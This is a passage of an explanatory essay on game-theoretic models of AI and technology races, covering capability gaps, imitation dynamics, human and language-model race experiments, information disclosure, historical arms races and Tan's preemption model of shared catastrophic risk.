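Stafford and colleagues consider what other countries could do if hostility grew between the United States and China while one of them led in some autonomous weapon. If the laggard were ready to deploy its best weapon before understanding the risks, outsiders might make the world safer by helping it catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get further ahead, so that the laggard gave up trying to deploy. Either could work in the model because the danger is greatest when the laggard is behind but still has a chance.

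For the same reason, too little help can be worse than none. Suppose low-tech performance in the chart's example is 12% instead of 14%, with enmity at 0.9. The laggard's attempt would then have only a 1% chance of success, so it waits, and the overall disaster risk from the gap is 7.8%. Help that raises this chance to 3% makes the laggard gamble and increases the overall risk to 41%. The risk falls to 6.8% only if the laggard reaches the leader's level of knowledge. An outsider trying to reduce the risk by helping would have to know how capable the laggard was and how much it feared defeat, and governments have reasons to hide both.

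Stafford and colleagues regard the comparison mainly as a way to identify dangerous moments in a race, and they warn against reading the result as general advice to change the gap. They think it may be more effective to reduce enmity through institutions that build trust, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology. In their model, lower enmity never raises the lowest disaster risk, whereas a change in the gap can raise or lower it.

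The gap may also change without anyone intending it. If cyber-espionage made technical secrets impossible to keep, bitter rivals would be level more often, which could make them more careful. But theft could also turn a harmless laggard into a capable one, and a leader that expected to lose its secrets soon would have reason to use its advantage while it lasted. Openness could bring in more competitors too, which Stafford and colleagues suspect would add to the danger, because each would have less hope of winning by waiting until the technology was safe.

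## Do people and language models race as the theory says?

In the models so far, rivals work out what each choice is worth and pick the best one. Real people may not calculate so carefully. In evolutionary game theory, players instead follow simple rules and copy whoever is doing well. Two experiments in 2026 used a race of this kind, one with people and one with language models.

### A race between players who copy success

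*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing through a series of steps towards a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money, and moves at speed 1, or skips them and moves at a faster speed s. Both also earn a smaller income each round from intermediate products, and the faster developer gets more of it. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and this probability is halved if it skips them only half the time.

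Each player in a large population follows one of three rules: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. Occasionally, a player compares its average payoff with another player's. If the other earns D more, the player adopts the other's rule with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βD)), where β is the strength of imitation. For example, if β is 0.1 and the other player earns 10 more, the probability is 73%. Players also sometimes switch rules at random. The model predicts how much time the population spends under each rule, rather than an equilibrium.

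Suppose the prize is near and far exceeds the income along the way. If both developers are safe, each gets half the prize on average. If both are unsafe, each gets that half only with probability 1 − p, but gets it sooner. Because the model counts payoffs per round, the extra speed multiplies the payoff by s. Both are therefore better off if both are safe whenever p is above 1 − 1/s.

Safe play spreads by imitation only if it earns more on average than unsafe play in a population split evenly between the two. A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and almost nothing against an unsafe one, while an unsafe player who avoids a setback wins the whole prize against a safe one. Safe play therefore spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

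With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all developed safely, but the population moves towards unsafe development. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones.

Reasoning players could do better than imitators in part of this range. When p is above about 67%, a developer that breaks mutual safety loses more than it gains, so mutual safety is an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt, but imitators still abandon it until p reaches 78%. The evolutionary model therefore predicts which of two equilibria a population will reach, whereas Stafford and colleagues report the least risky one. The prediction also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues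 (2020) find that unsafe development becomes rarer when a few developers have many rivals and most have only a few.

In the basic model, a setback harms only the unsafe developer. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which it wipes out the safe rival's earnings as well. This change has almost no effect in a short race, because a safe developer that has lost the prize has few other earnings to lose. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize, it makes unsafe development more common, because developing safely no longer protects a developer's earnings from a setback.

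### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this race online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice, and earned these points:

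| Points for a player who chooses... | if the rival chooses Safe | if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Choosing Safe moved a company forward by 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved it forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 0.2 chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or each won 50 if they were tied.

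Only the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback, which wiped out all the points that player had earned in the race. The loser kept its points however often it had chosen Unsafe. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk in the 60% treatment.

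Fernández Domingos and Han derive formulas for the points that players can expect if each sticks to one choice throughout:

| Expected points | 10% treatment | 60% treatment | 90% treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe, against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe, against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

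If these were the only strategies, mutual Unsafe play would be the only equilibrium in the 10% treatment. In the other two, mutual Safe play would also be an equilibrium. But players can also react to each other, so always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in any treatment, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, copy the other player from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race, this rival's risk of a setback is 10% even in the 90% treatment.

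When two copying strategies are added, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe, both players choose Unsafe throughout in every equilibrium of the 10% and 60% treatments. In the 90% treatment, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other. This works because a player can do better by losing the race. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then copies stays half a step behind, never risks a setback, and averages 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for keeping level by always choosing Unsafe.

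If disaster were shared, hanging back would no longer protect a player. Suppose a winner's setback also wiped out the loser's points, and tied players shared a single draw. Hanging back in the 90% treatment would then be worth about 1.7 points, less than keeping level, so mutual Unsafe play would again be an equilibrium.

### What people chose

According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), the evolutionary model with strong imitation predicts 99% Unsafe play in the 10% treatment, 98% in the 60% treatment and 2% in the 90% treatment. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time in those treatments. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered comparison of the 60% and 90% treatments showed no difference. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict their choices in the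 race.

People chose Unsafe significantly more often in the 10% treatment than in the other two. But the researchers added that treatment later, after seeing that behaviour differed from their original predictions. Also, 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment, and the difference in Unsafe choices is not significant in regressions that control for nationality and other personal characteristics.

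The evolutionary model can reproduce the averages if imitation is much weaker and random switching more frequent. At the best-fitting imitation strength, β = 0.01, a player copies someone earning 50 points more just 62% of the time. This is weak support for the theory, because the settings that fit the data also remove the sharp drop in Unsafe play that the model originally predicted.

The stakes were also small. The prize was worth £2, and choosing Unsafe instead of Safe earned about 3 pence more per round. Participants knew the exact risk and could see their rival's progress, which rivals developing a new technology usually can't.

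### Did falling behind make people reckless?

The clearest pattern was that people responded to their rivals' choices. The odds of choosing Unsafe (the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe) were more than twice as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after it chose Safe.

The evidence about position is weaker than the paper's title suggests, although it bears directly on the prediction that a frustrated laggard will gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han report that participants who were behind chose Unsafe more readily. Their most detailed regression lets the effect of position depend on what both players did in the previous round. Its coefficients imply these changes in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step that a player is ahead:

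| Previous round | Change in the odds for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −7% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

Being behind therefore goes with more Unsafe play if the player's last choice was Safe, and with less if it was Unsafe. The paper reports a test only for the first row, and the result is barely significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice of the race (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression with one effect of position for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant. These analyses were not planned in advance, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they show associations, not causes.

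Even a clear effect of position would not be strong evidence for the frustrated laggard. A participant who was sure to lose gained 1.4 points in every round by choosing Unsafe and ran no risk, because only winners could suffer the setback. For a sure winner in the 90% treatment, each Unsafe choice in a nine-round race added 10 percentage points to the risk of losing more than 100 points. Selfish players would therefore be more reckless when behind even if they had no hope of catching up. In Stafford and colleagues' game, by contrast, a reckless laggard risks destroying both rivals, and does so only because success would win the race.

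### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the same two-player race to seven language models and compared their choices with those of the human participants. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The share for people was 56%.

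The models also responded to risk in different ways, as these rates of Unsafe play show. The human figures start from the second round.

| Player | 10% treatment | 60% treatment | 90% treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

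Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time in the 10% treatment and almost never in the 90% treatment. Its overall rate was 33%, so it must have almost never chosen Unsafe in the 60% treatment either. Two players trying to maximize their combined points would do the same, because they earn slightly more when both play Unsafe than when both play Safe at 10%, and much less at 60% and 90%. This doesn't show that the model made that calculation. Its only opponent was a copy of itself, so we can infer little about how it would treat a rival with different habits.

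GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next one. For people, the rival's last move was the best predictor. Individual people also differed from each other far more than separate runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

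These choices may not reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was right 97% of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. The seven models in the comparison didn't take this test and may have understood the race better.

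Pham and colleagues varied how the prompt described the company's executive, using six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company's choice of prompt could therefore matter more than its choice of model.

### Races with three to five models

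Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew. The comparison is imperfect because the payoffs also changed. If every company chooses Safe, each earns 0.33 points a round in a race of three but loses 0.2 in a race of five.

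Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was in last place. With a risk-loving executive, leaders chose Unsafe more often than those in last place, 63% of the time compared with 50%. Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal occurs because Unsafe moves are faster, so the companies in front tend to be those that were already choosing Unsafe. The same problem affects the human data, where winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experiment could separate the effect of position from the effect of past choices by giving some players a head start at random.

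### Experiments in which everyone can lose

Neither experiment can show whether players would risk a disaster that harms both sides. The closest tests of a shared loss are collective-risk games, which don't involve a race. Members of a group pay into a common fund, and if the fund misses its target, everyone may lose what they have left. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), groups of people play such a game for five rounds. They must contribute an average of six tokens each in a round, and if they fall short, there is an 80% chance that they all earn nothing.

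*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to raise a total of 120. If they fail, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a known probability. If everyone pays an equal share, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If one player pays nothing while the others pay equal shares, the group misses its target, and that player expects to keep 40 units multiplied by the chance of escaping the catastrophe. Equal shares are therefore an equilibrium if the probability of catastrophe is at least 50%. Paying nothing is also always an equilibrium if nobody else pays, so players have the same problem of trust as in the stag hunt.

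In earlier experiments, groups of people reached the target mostly when the risk was high. Four of the five language models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk and contributing could only lower their earnings. Several correctly identified the better choice when asked directly, but their contributions hardly changed. Their cooperation therefore doesn't show that they were responding to the risk.

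Cooperation was also fragile when Huynh and colleagues mixed different models in one group. If the other players each contributed exactly their share, one player who stopped contributing in the last round could make the group miss the target.

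## What changes when rivals do not know each other's capability?

Players in the experimental race could see each other's progress, and the rivals in Stafford and colleagues' game observe both knowledge levels. Real rivals usually try to hide their progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares races in which states know every state's capability, only their own, or none. It adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams give up safety to get ahead.

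### Capability, safety and luck

Most of the rules are the same as in the earlier model. Each of two states has a random capability x between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s, and the winner's attempt causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs are also unchanged, and e still stands for enmity.

In the earlier model, the team with the higher performance always wins. Here, a state whose performance is ahead by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)), where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead improves the odds. A lead of 0.1 gives a 60% chance of winning if m is 4, 73% if m is 10 and over 99% if m is 50. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

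Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one and extra effort brings predictable progress. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the same work, applies the idea to AI. A lead in computing power is decisive if training known algorithms with more of it is enough to produce a transformative system, but if researchers still have to discover the right algorithm, a laggard may find it first.

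### Three states of knowledge

In the first case, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Both then choose the same safety level, where the gain from a small cut in safety equals the added danger, as in the earlier model. This level is s = 1/(2er), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and r is the average rate at which a state's chance of winning rises as it gives up safety. Luck lowers r because cutting corners changes the result less often, so both states are more careful. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, the values in the article's main chart, the disaster risk is 20% without luck, 11% at a decisiveness of 10 and zero at a decisiveness of 4.

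If each state knows only its own capability, strong states choose more safety than weak ones, since they can afford to give up some performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive a formula for this case too. Let F(c) be the probability that the rival's capability, adjusted for luck, is below c. A state with capability x then chooses

s(x) = ∫ F(c)^e dc / F(x)^e,

with the integral running from minus infinity to x and a maximum of 1 for s. Without luck, this simplifies to x/(1 + e).

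When both capabilities are public, each state's choice of safety level depends on the gap between them. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium. It has no general formula, so they compute it with an adapted version of a program from Modeling Cooperation, but two cases have simple formulas. Without luck, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by the enmity e, as in the earlier model. If the states are tied, each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), up to 1, where m is decisiveness. With an enmity of 0.9, that level is 0.56 at a decisiveness of 4 and 0.22 at 10, and it approaches zero as decisiveness rises and luck disappears.

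### When a revelation helps and when it harms

Take an enmity of 0.9 and no luck, so that the leader always wins. The table compares two pairs of states before and after each learns the other's capability:

| Capabilities | Leader's safety, each knows only its own | Disaster risk | Leader's safety, both public | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.78 | 22% |
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 0.63 | 37% | 0.11 | 89% |

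The leader in the first pair takes large risks while it does not know its rival's capability, because the rival might be just behind it. Once it learns that the rival is far behind, it can use most of its lead for safety. The leader in the second pair knows that it is strong and assumes that most rivals would be weaker, so it starts out fairly careful. When it learns that its rival is almost level, it abandons nearly all its precautions.

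If decisiveness is 4 and both capabilities are public, luck lowers the close pair's disaster risk from 89% to 44%. Neither rival can be sure of winning by cutting corners, so they cut fewer, choosing safety levels of 0.59 and 0.53. In the distant pair, the leader is even safer than before, at 0.91, but it now loses 29% of the time to a laggard with a safety level of only 0.44, so the risk stays at 22%.

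The first effect usually outweighs the second, so more decisive races tend to be more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are unknown or private, risk rises with decisiveness unless risk is zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher in a race without luck than in one decided almost entirely by luck. In their computations for this case, risk rises steeply with decisiveness at first, then falls slightly once decisiveness exceeds 20.

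### Is openness safer when luck matters?

The article's best-known result averages over all possible pairs. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above 6 and less dangerous below 6. The risks in the last two columns come from the winner's average safety, which the draft's appendix gives at two points. The first column and the bottom row come from the formulas.

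| Decisiveness | No capability known | Each state knows its own | Both capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to different sources of danger. Public information is dangerous mainly when states are close in capability, and these close rivals quickly become more careful as the result depends more on luck. Private information is dangerous mainly because weak states take risks without knowing whom they face, and they change their behavior less as luck matters more. They therefore recommend openness in the early stages of research, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy near the end.

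The formula for the private case appears to be wrong when luck matters. Suppose μ is zero, so that both states have the same capability and know it. The unknown, private and public cases are then identical and should give the same safety level. With an enmity of 1, the solutions for the unknown and public cases both give 2/m, but the private formula gives about 1.39/m. At a decisiveness (m) of 4, the disaster risk is 65% under the private formula and 50% under the other two.

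The mistake seems to come from the derivation in the draft's appendix, which treats a rival's luck as part of the capability it considers when choosing its level of safety. No state knows its luck when it makes that choice. The error disappears in a race without luck, but it overstates the danger of private information in less decisive races, which is where the reversal occurs.

We can instead solve the private case numerically from the rules of the game. With the values in the table and a decisiveness of 4, the disaster risk is about 23%, not 36%. This makes private information safer than public information, which carries a risk of 31%. Private information is also safer at a decisiveness of 3, where the risk is about 14%, compared with 18% for public information. So with these parameters, the claim that openness becomes safer as decisiveness falls does not hold at either point. The opposing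 effects of a revelation already appear in the race without luck, so they do not depend on the faulty formula.

### Comparison with the 2016 result

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and the same holds in the model with luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that ignorance is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. Their proof uses the private formula, but the numerical solution at a decisiveness of 4 gives the same ranking: the risk is zero under ignorance and 23% when teams know only their own capability. The draft's argument that ignorance is also at least as safe as full openness rests on graphs for a few extreme parameter values.

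The two papers disagree about whether telling rivals each other's capability adds to the danger when each already knows its own. The 2016 paper finds that it does, but Emery and colleagues attribute this result to two extreme assumptions, that the slightest lead in performance guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The first assumption does exaggerate the danger between close rivals, since states with equal capability keep some of their precautions when luck also affects who wins.

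But public knowledge could already be safer than private knowledge in the 2016 model, which did not include luck. In the earlier example with two teams, an enmity of 0.6 and a μ of 1, private knowledge led to disaster 58% of the time and public knowledge 48%. When μ is small, even the strongest possible team has little capability to trade for safety, so a team that knows only its own capability takes large risks. When μ is large, two weak teams rarely face each other, and most of the danger comes from pairs of teams with similar capabilities.

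With an enmity of 0.9, the 2016 formulas put the dividing line at a μ of about 1.44, which matches the later article's chart. This is why the two risks in the bottom row of the table are equal. The article also gives a general condition for when openness is more dangerous. That condition would put the line at 2.84, but it doesn't follow from the 2016 formulas.

Secrecy has a further drawback when states can watch each other and respond, which neither model allows. Gan summarizes Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's other race, when firms have difficulty seeing whether a rival has stopped, each can end up holding out for the other to stop first.

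### When the loser can also cause a disaster

States often test a technology before anyone has won, and a test by the eventual loser can go wrong too. To represent this, Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the winner's safety level with a weighted average of both states' levels, with weight γ (between 1/2 and 1) on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. In the basic model γ is 1, so only the winner's safety level matters.

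The risk of disaster rises as the loser's precautions count for more. If no capability is known, the safety level in the basic model's formula is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), where γ is the winner's share of influence on safety and e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, a μ of 1.44 and a decisiveness of 5, the risk is 1% when only the winner's precautions matter and 46% when both states' precautions count equally.

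This happens because a state that wins now bears less of the danger created by giving up some of its own safety. Some of its precautions instead protect its rival's victory, an outcome the state hardly values when enmity is high. Economists call this a public-good problem, since each side bears the burden of precautions that partly benefit the other. When states know their capabilities, there is also a selection effect, because the loser is more likely to be weak and weak states tend to take fewer precautions. For public capabilities, these conclusions rest on computations, which also show that a large share for the loser or high decisiveness makes the race very dangerous even at fairly low enmity, and that the two together are worse than either alone.

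In the careful-or-reckless game, letting the loser cause a disaster can instead make both rivals careful, because a second reckless attempt adds a separate chance of disaster. In the weighted average, giving the loser a larger share gives the winner a smaller one, so a state that cuts its own safety and wins adds less danger than before. Whether a dangerous loser makes states more careful therefore depends on whether its attempt adds to the total danger or replaces part of the winner's contribution.

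### Historical races

In one of the five cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the model, the US Air Force believed in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rapidly built up its own, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state takes risks even if it only believes it is behind, and that credible evidence about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

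The numbers support this argument only weakly. The United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. Arsenal size also doesn't measure how many precautions a state skipped, only how fast it was building.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrates the case of a large capability gap that everyone can see. States such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but didn't join a race they were likely to lose. They also had other reasons for restraint, because the treaty offers access to civilian technology and a weapons programme risks international retaliation.

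The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a small Soviet lead. President Eisenhower had made speed a low priority for the American satellite programme, but after the launch he made it urgent. A rushed American attempt failed in December, and the United States reached orbit in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear programme hidden. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to race.

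The atomic bomb illustrates a rise in decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain that a bomb was possible and about how long it would take to build. The United States increased its spending and, by the article's account, gave safety less weight. But it had also entered the war by then, which increased its fear of a German victory. The case fits the prediction about decisiveness, but an increase in enmity would have had the same effect.

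## Does a worse disaster make the rivals more cautious?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the severity of a disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy, even though a worse disaster gives them more to lose. The disaster harms both rivals whoever causes it, so letting the other go first gives no protection.

### Why waiting usually has a value

Tan builds on the theory of real options, which assigns a value to the freedom to postpone an irreversible investment. Suppose a project costs 10 and will prove next year to be worth either 20 or 4, with equal probability. Investing now yields 12 − 10 = 2 on average. Waiting a year and investing only if the project proves to be worth 20 yields 10 half the time, or 5 on average.

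A rival who can take the project first removes this advantage, because waiting then yields nothing while investing now still yields 2. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, found two kinds of equilibrium for two firms in this position. In the first, competition reduces the value of waiting and one firm invests before the other. In the second, both firms wait longer than a single firm would.

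### How the cost of disaster cancels out

In Tan's model, two rivals can each deploy AGI at a cost of I. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The deployment is safe with probability p, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, AGI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. If it isn't, a disaster costs each rival D. The expected payoffs are:

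- Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

Each rival prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. Both payoffs contain (1 − p)D, which cancels, so leading is better when V is above I/((1 − 2S)p), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. He expects S to be close to zero because the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

A lone actor choosing between deploying now and never deploying would need a positive payoff, which requires V to be above (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p). A social planner, who adds up both rivals' payoffs, counts the disaster twice and deploys only if V is above (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p. With a deployment cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety and nothing for the follower, the thresholds are:

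| Cost of disaster to each rival | Rivals deploy above | Lone actor deploys above | Planner deploys above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Tan's "suicide region" lies between the thresholds for a lone actor and for rivals. If a disaster causes a loss of 100 and AGI is worth 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each rival would rather deploy at a loss than let the other deploy.

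The region widens as the disaster gets worse, from 12.5 in the first row to 50 in the last. (Tan's proof subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion is right.) The rivals deploy at the same point as before, so a worse disaster doesn't make them more eager, but more of their deployments have a negative expected value.

### Making the leader pay, or share

Tan considers two ways to delay deployment. The first is a liability that doesn't cancel out because only the leader pays it. A liability of twice the disaster cost D raises the rivals' threshold to the planner's. In the example with a disaster cost of 100, the liability is 200.

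The leader would have to deposit the money in advance, because nobody could collect it after a disaster that destroyed everything. It would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. But in Tan's formula, the leader loses the money only with probability 1 − p. If it lost the money for every uncertified deployment, a deposit of 40 would be enough in the example. Tan concedes that his own figure would be impossibly large if the disaster were global ruin, and the same is true of 40. He expects smaller deposits to help somewhat, and thinks the rule suits severe accidents that society would survive.

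The second remedy is a binding promise to share the winnings. To match the planner's threshold, the follower's share must be (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D), or 40% in the example. The required share rises with the severity of the disaster but stays below one half, because with equal shares nobody would gain by going first. Tan recommends combining the two remedies, since a leader might accept even a large penalty in exchange for total dominance.

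### What would the rival do if one side waited?

The cancellation depends on the assumption, built into the follower's payoff, that the rival deploys at the same moment and with the same risk whatever the follower does. In nuclear deterrence, which Tan uses as a comparison, a state that refrains from a first strike can avoid a nuclear war if its enemy also refrains, so the harm from a war counts against striking. Counting the harm from a disaster in the same way would raise the threshold in the example from 12.5 to 37.5.

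The careful-or-reckless game has the same structure. Suppose the loss from a disaster is D instead of 1, with a disaster probability of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.6. Against a reckless rival, the chance of disaster is 20% whatever a player does, so D doesn't affect the choice and recklessness is always the best reply. Against a careful rival, a player's own recklessness creates the danger, so a larger D makes recklessness less attractive. Mutual care becomes an equilibrium once D reaches 1.5, but mutual recklessness remains one however large D becomes.

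The cancellation fails completely if each reckless attempt carries a separate chance of disaster. A player facing a reckless rival can then reduce the overall risk from 36% to 20% by being careful. Mutual recklessness is the only equilibrium when D is below 1.5, and mutual care is the only one when D is above 1.8. Between these values, both are equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar progression as the risk of disaster rises. At first only racing is possible, then both racing and pacing are, and finally only pacing is.

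Tan's suicide region can be read the same way. Suppose each rival gets zero if neither deploys. Deploying has a negative payoff inside the region, so a rival that expects the other to wait does better to wait too. If it expects the other to deploy, it does better to deploy. The game inside the region is therefore a stag hunt, and as the region widens, mutual waiting is an equilibrium in more cases. In the example where V is 30, mutual waiting is an equilibrium only if the loss from a disaster is at least 70.

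Abraham and colleagues reached a similar result, but Tan replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. His reply assumes that restraint has already failed. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also concludes that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

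A stronger defence of Tan's view is that mutual waiting may unravel. Suppose AGI is worth 30, a disaster means a loss of 100, and both rivals can watch safety research steadily raise the chance of a safe deployment. They plan to wait until that chance reaches 95% and then toss a coin to decide who deploys. Each expects 4.25 from this plan, but could expect almost 13.5 by deploying just before the toss. The other can foresee this and plan to deploy earlier still. The same reasoning keeps moving deployment earlier, until the chance of safety is only one in three and leading is no better than following. Each rival then expects to lose about 67. If the disaster were ten times as bad, they would deploy at the same point and expect to lose ten times as much.

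Tan does not analyze this timing problem. His thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, and he leaves it to later research to value the option to wait. Fudenberg and Tirole analyzed such a game in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). They showed that the threat of preemption makes two firms' payoffs equal, but that there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough. In a race for a decisive strategic advantage the gain is very large, which favours Tan's conclusion.

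Unravelling also requires both sides to foresee progress. In Stafford and colleagues' game, mastery arrives suddenly, so neither rival can plan to act just before it, and two rivals with low enmity can wait for it. Tan allows another exception. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the threat of preemption and weigh the full harm of a disaster. He warns that the same monitoring could provoke a laggard to deploy an unsafe system once it learns that the leader is nearly ready.

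### How bad and how likely

In Tan's model, the severity of a disaster does not affect the preemption threshold, but a higher probability of disaster raises the threshold because the leader collects the prize only if the deployment is safe. If the chance of safety falls from 80% to 40%, the threshold in the example doubles from 12.5 to 25, so the rivals wait for a more valuable prize.

This weakens Tan's prediction about warning shots, which are limited disasters that alert people to a larger danger. He expects warning shots not to slow the race, because they would only raise the rivals' estimate of how bad a catastrophe would be. But the rivals can also learn from an accident that a catastrophe is more likely than they thought, and Tan's formula implies that they would then wait longer.

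Severity also matters in Tan's model if the rivals' deployments are not equally safe. Suppose one rival believes that its own deployment has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's has a 70% chance. If a disaster has a severity of 50, this rival's threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25, and if the severity is 100, it will deploy at any positive value of AGI. The worse a disaster would be, the more it wants to prevent the other's less safe deployment. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Both rivals can believe that their own deployment is safer, in which case a worse disaster makes both hurry. The formula also implies that a worse disaster makes a rival more cautious if it thinks the other's deployment is safer, though Tan does not discuss this. If the rival in the example instead gives the other's deployment a 90% chance of being safe, its threshold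 rises to 25 at a severity of 100 and to 37.5 at a severity of 200.

In Stafford and colleagues' game, making a disaster worse while defeat stays the same lowers enmity, because enmity is the loss from defeat as a fraction of the loss from disaster. A disaster 1.5 times as bad would lower enmity from 0.3 to 0.2, which, as described earlier, makes it possible for tied rivals to wait without risk. A higher probability of disaster has less predictable effects, because it can make the rivals hold back or make the same attempts more dangerous.

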